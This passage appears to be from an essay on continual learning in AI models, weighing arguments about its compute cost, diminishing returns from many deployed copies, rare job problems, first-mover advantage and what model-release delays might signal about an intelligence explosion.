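Greenblatt pointed out in the Dwarkesh Podcast comments that this may not happen quickly if efficient learning takes a lot of computing. By his figures, 3 × 10²³ operations over 30 years is 10²² a year. A million copies that each learned for a year, as efficiently as a person, would use 10²⁸ operations, or ten training runs of 10²⁷. Customers would pay for some of this, because the copies would be working while they learned, but it would still be a major expense for a company. A less efficient learner would need far more computing.

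In December 2025, Patel explained why he expected gradual gains. He thought an AI company would make some early progress on continual learning, and rivals would work out how by using its product, then soon copy and slightly improve it. He noted that earlier advantages that were supposed to be self-reinforcing, such as data from chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition.

He also thought the diminishing returns from extra copies might follow a power law. If what the model learns grows with the number of copies raised to the power 0.2, a thousand times as many copies would teach it only about four times as much. His example was consulting, where he doubted that the millionth copy would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed.

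A reader replying on the Dwarkesh Podcast site granted that consulting might not have a very long tail of rare problems, but thought that many other jobs do. If a problem comes up once in 100,000 assignments and 1,000 copies each do one assignment, there is a 1% chance that any of them meets it. If a million copies do, about ten will. The reader added that replacing a person completely is very different from helping one, and rare problems are often why the person is still needed. Developers of self-driving cars spent decades on such cases. Returns may therefore diminish quickly for most of a job but slowly for the rare problems that determine whether a firm still needs a person.

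The speed of learning matters as well as its breadth. A reader on Astral Codex Ten expected a crisis well before models learn as fast as people. Another reader replied with the example of a model that learns 100 times more slowly than people. A manager would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten, and correct a mistake 200 times before the model stopped making it. No firm would accept that from one copy. Thousands of copies doing the same task for a large employer might get through the repetitions in a day, so the same model could be useful to an airline's call centre but not to Patel.

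By August 2026 Patel had become less sure that nobody would pull far ahead. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's list of predictions, he expected the advantage of being ahead to grow faster once deployment becomes a form of training. The best model would attract the most demanding work, learn from it and improve further. Customers would also find it hard to switch suppliers, because they would have to give up an assistant with months of experience at their firm.

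This seems to conflict with his December view that rivals would catch up within months. The two views can both be true if rivals can easily copy the method but not the experience. The value of that experience to the leader then depends on how fast its returns diminish, which Patel does not discuss in his August essay.

Large organisations would probably feel the effects first. Patel calculates that a provider runs a large model efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 responses at once from the same weights. A big company with its own continually trained weights could have enough traffic for that. An individual with personal weights might get less than a hundredth as much output from the same computing. The firm with one bookkeeper would again feel the effects last, unless cheap add-ons could store what the model had learned about it.

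Firms would take time to reorganise even after a breakthrough in the laboratory. In a July 2026 keynote, reproduced in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He allowed that a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement would be an exception to his general view of AI as a normal technology. Forecasts of slow job automation and fast research automation can therefore both be right for some years.

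How soon AI companies release their best models may be an early sign of which explosion is under way. In an explosion inside the laboratory, a company benefits from keeping its best model in-house to do research. If models learned mainly from customers, each month of delay would give a rival who released sooner an extra month of experience. Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June, which Patel counts as four months of lost learning in the second case. But the American government's involvement lengthened the delay, and companies also hold models back for safety reasons, so a long gap alone is weak evidence of an explosion inside the laboratory.
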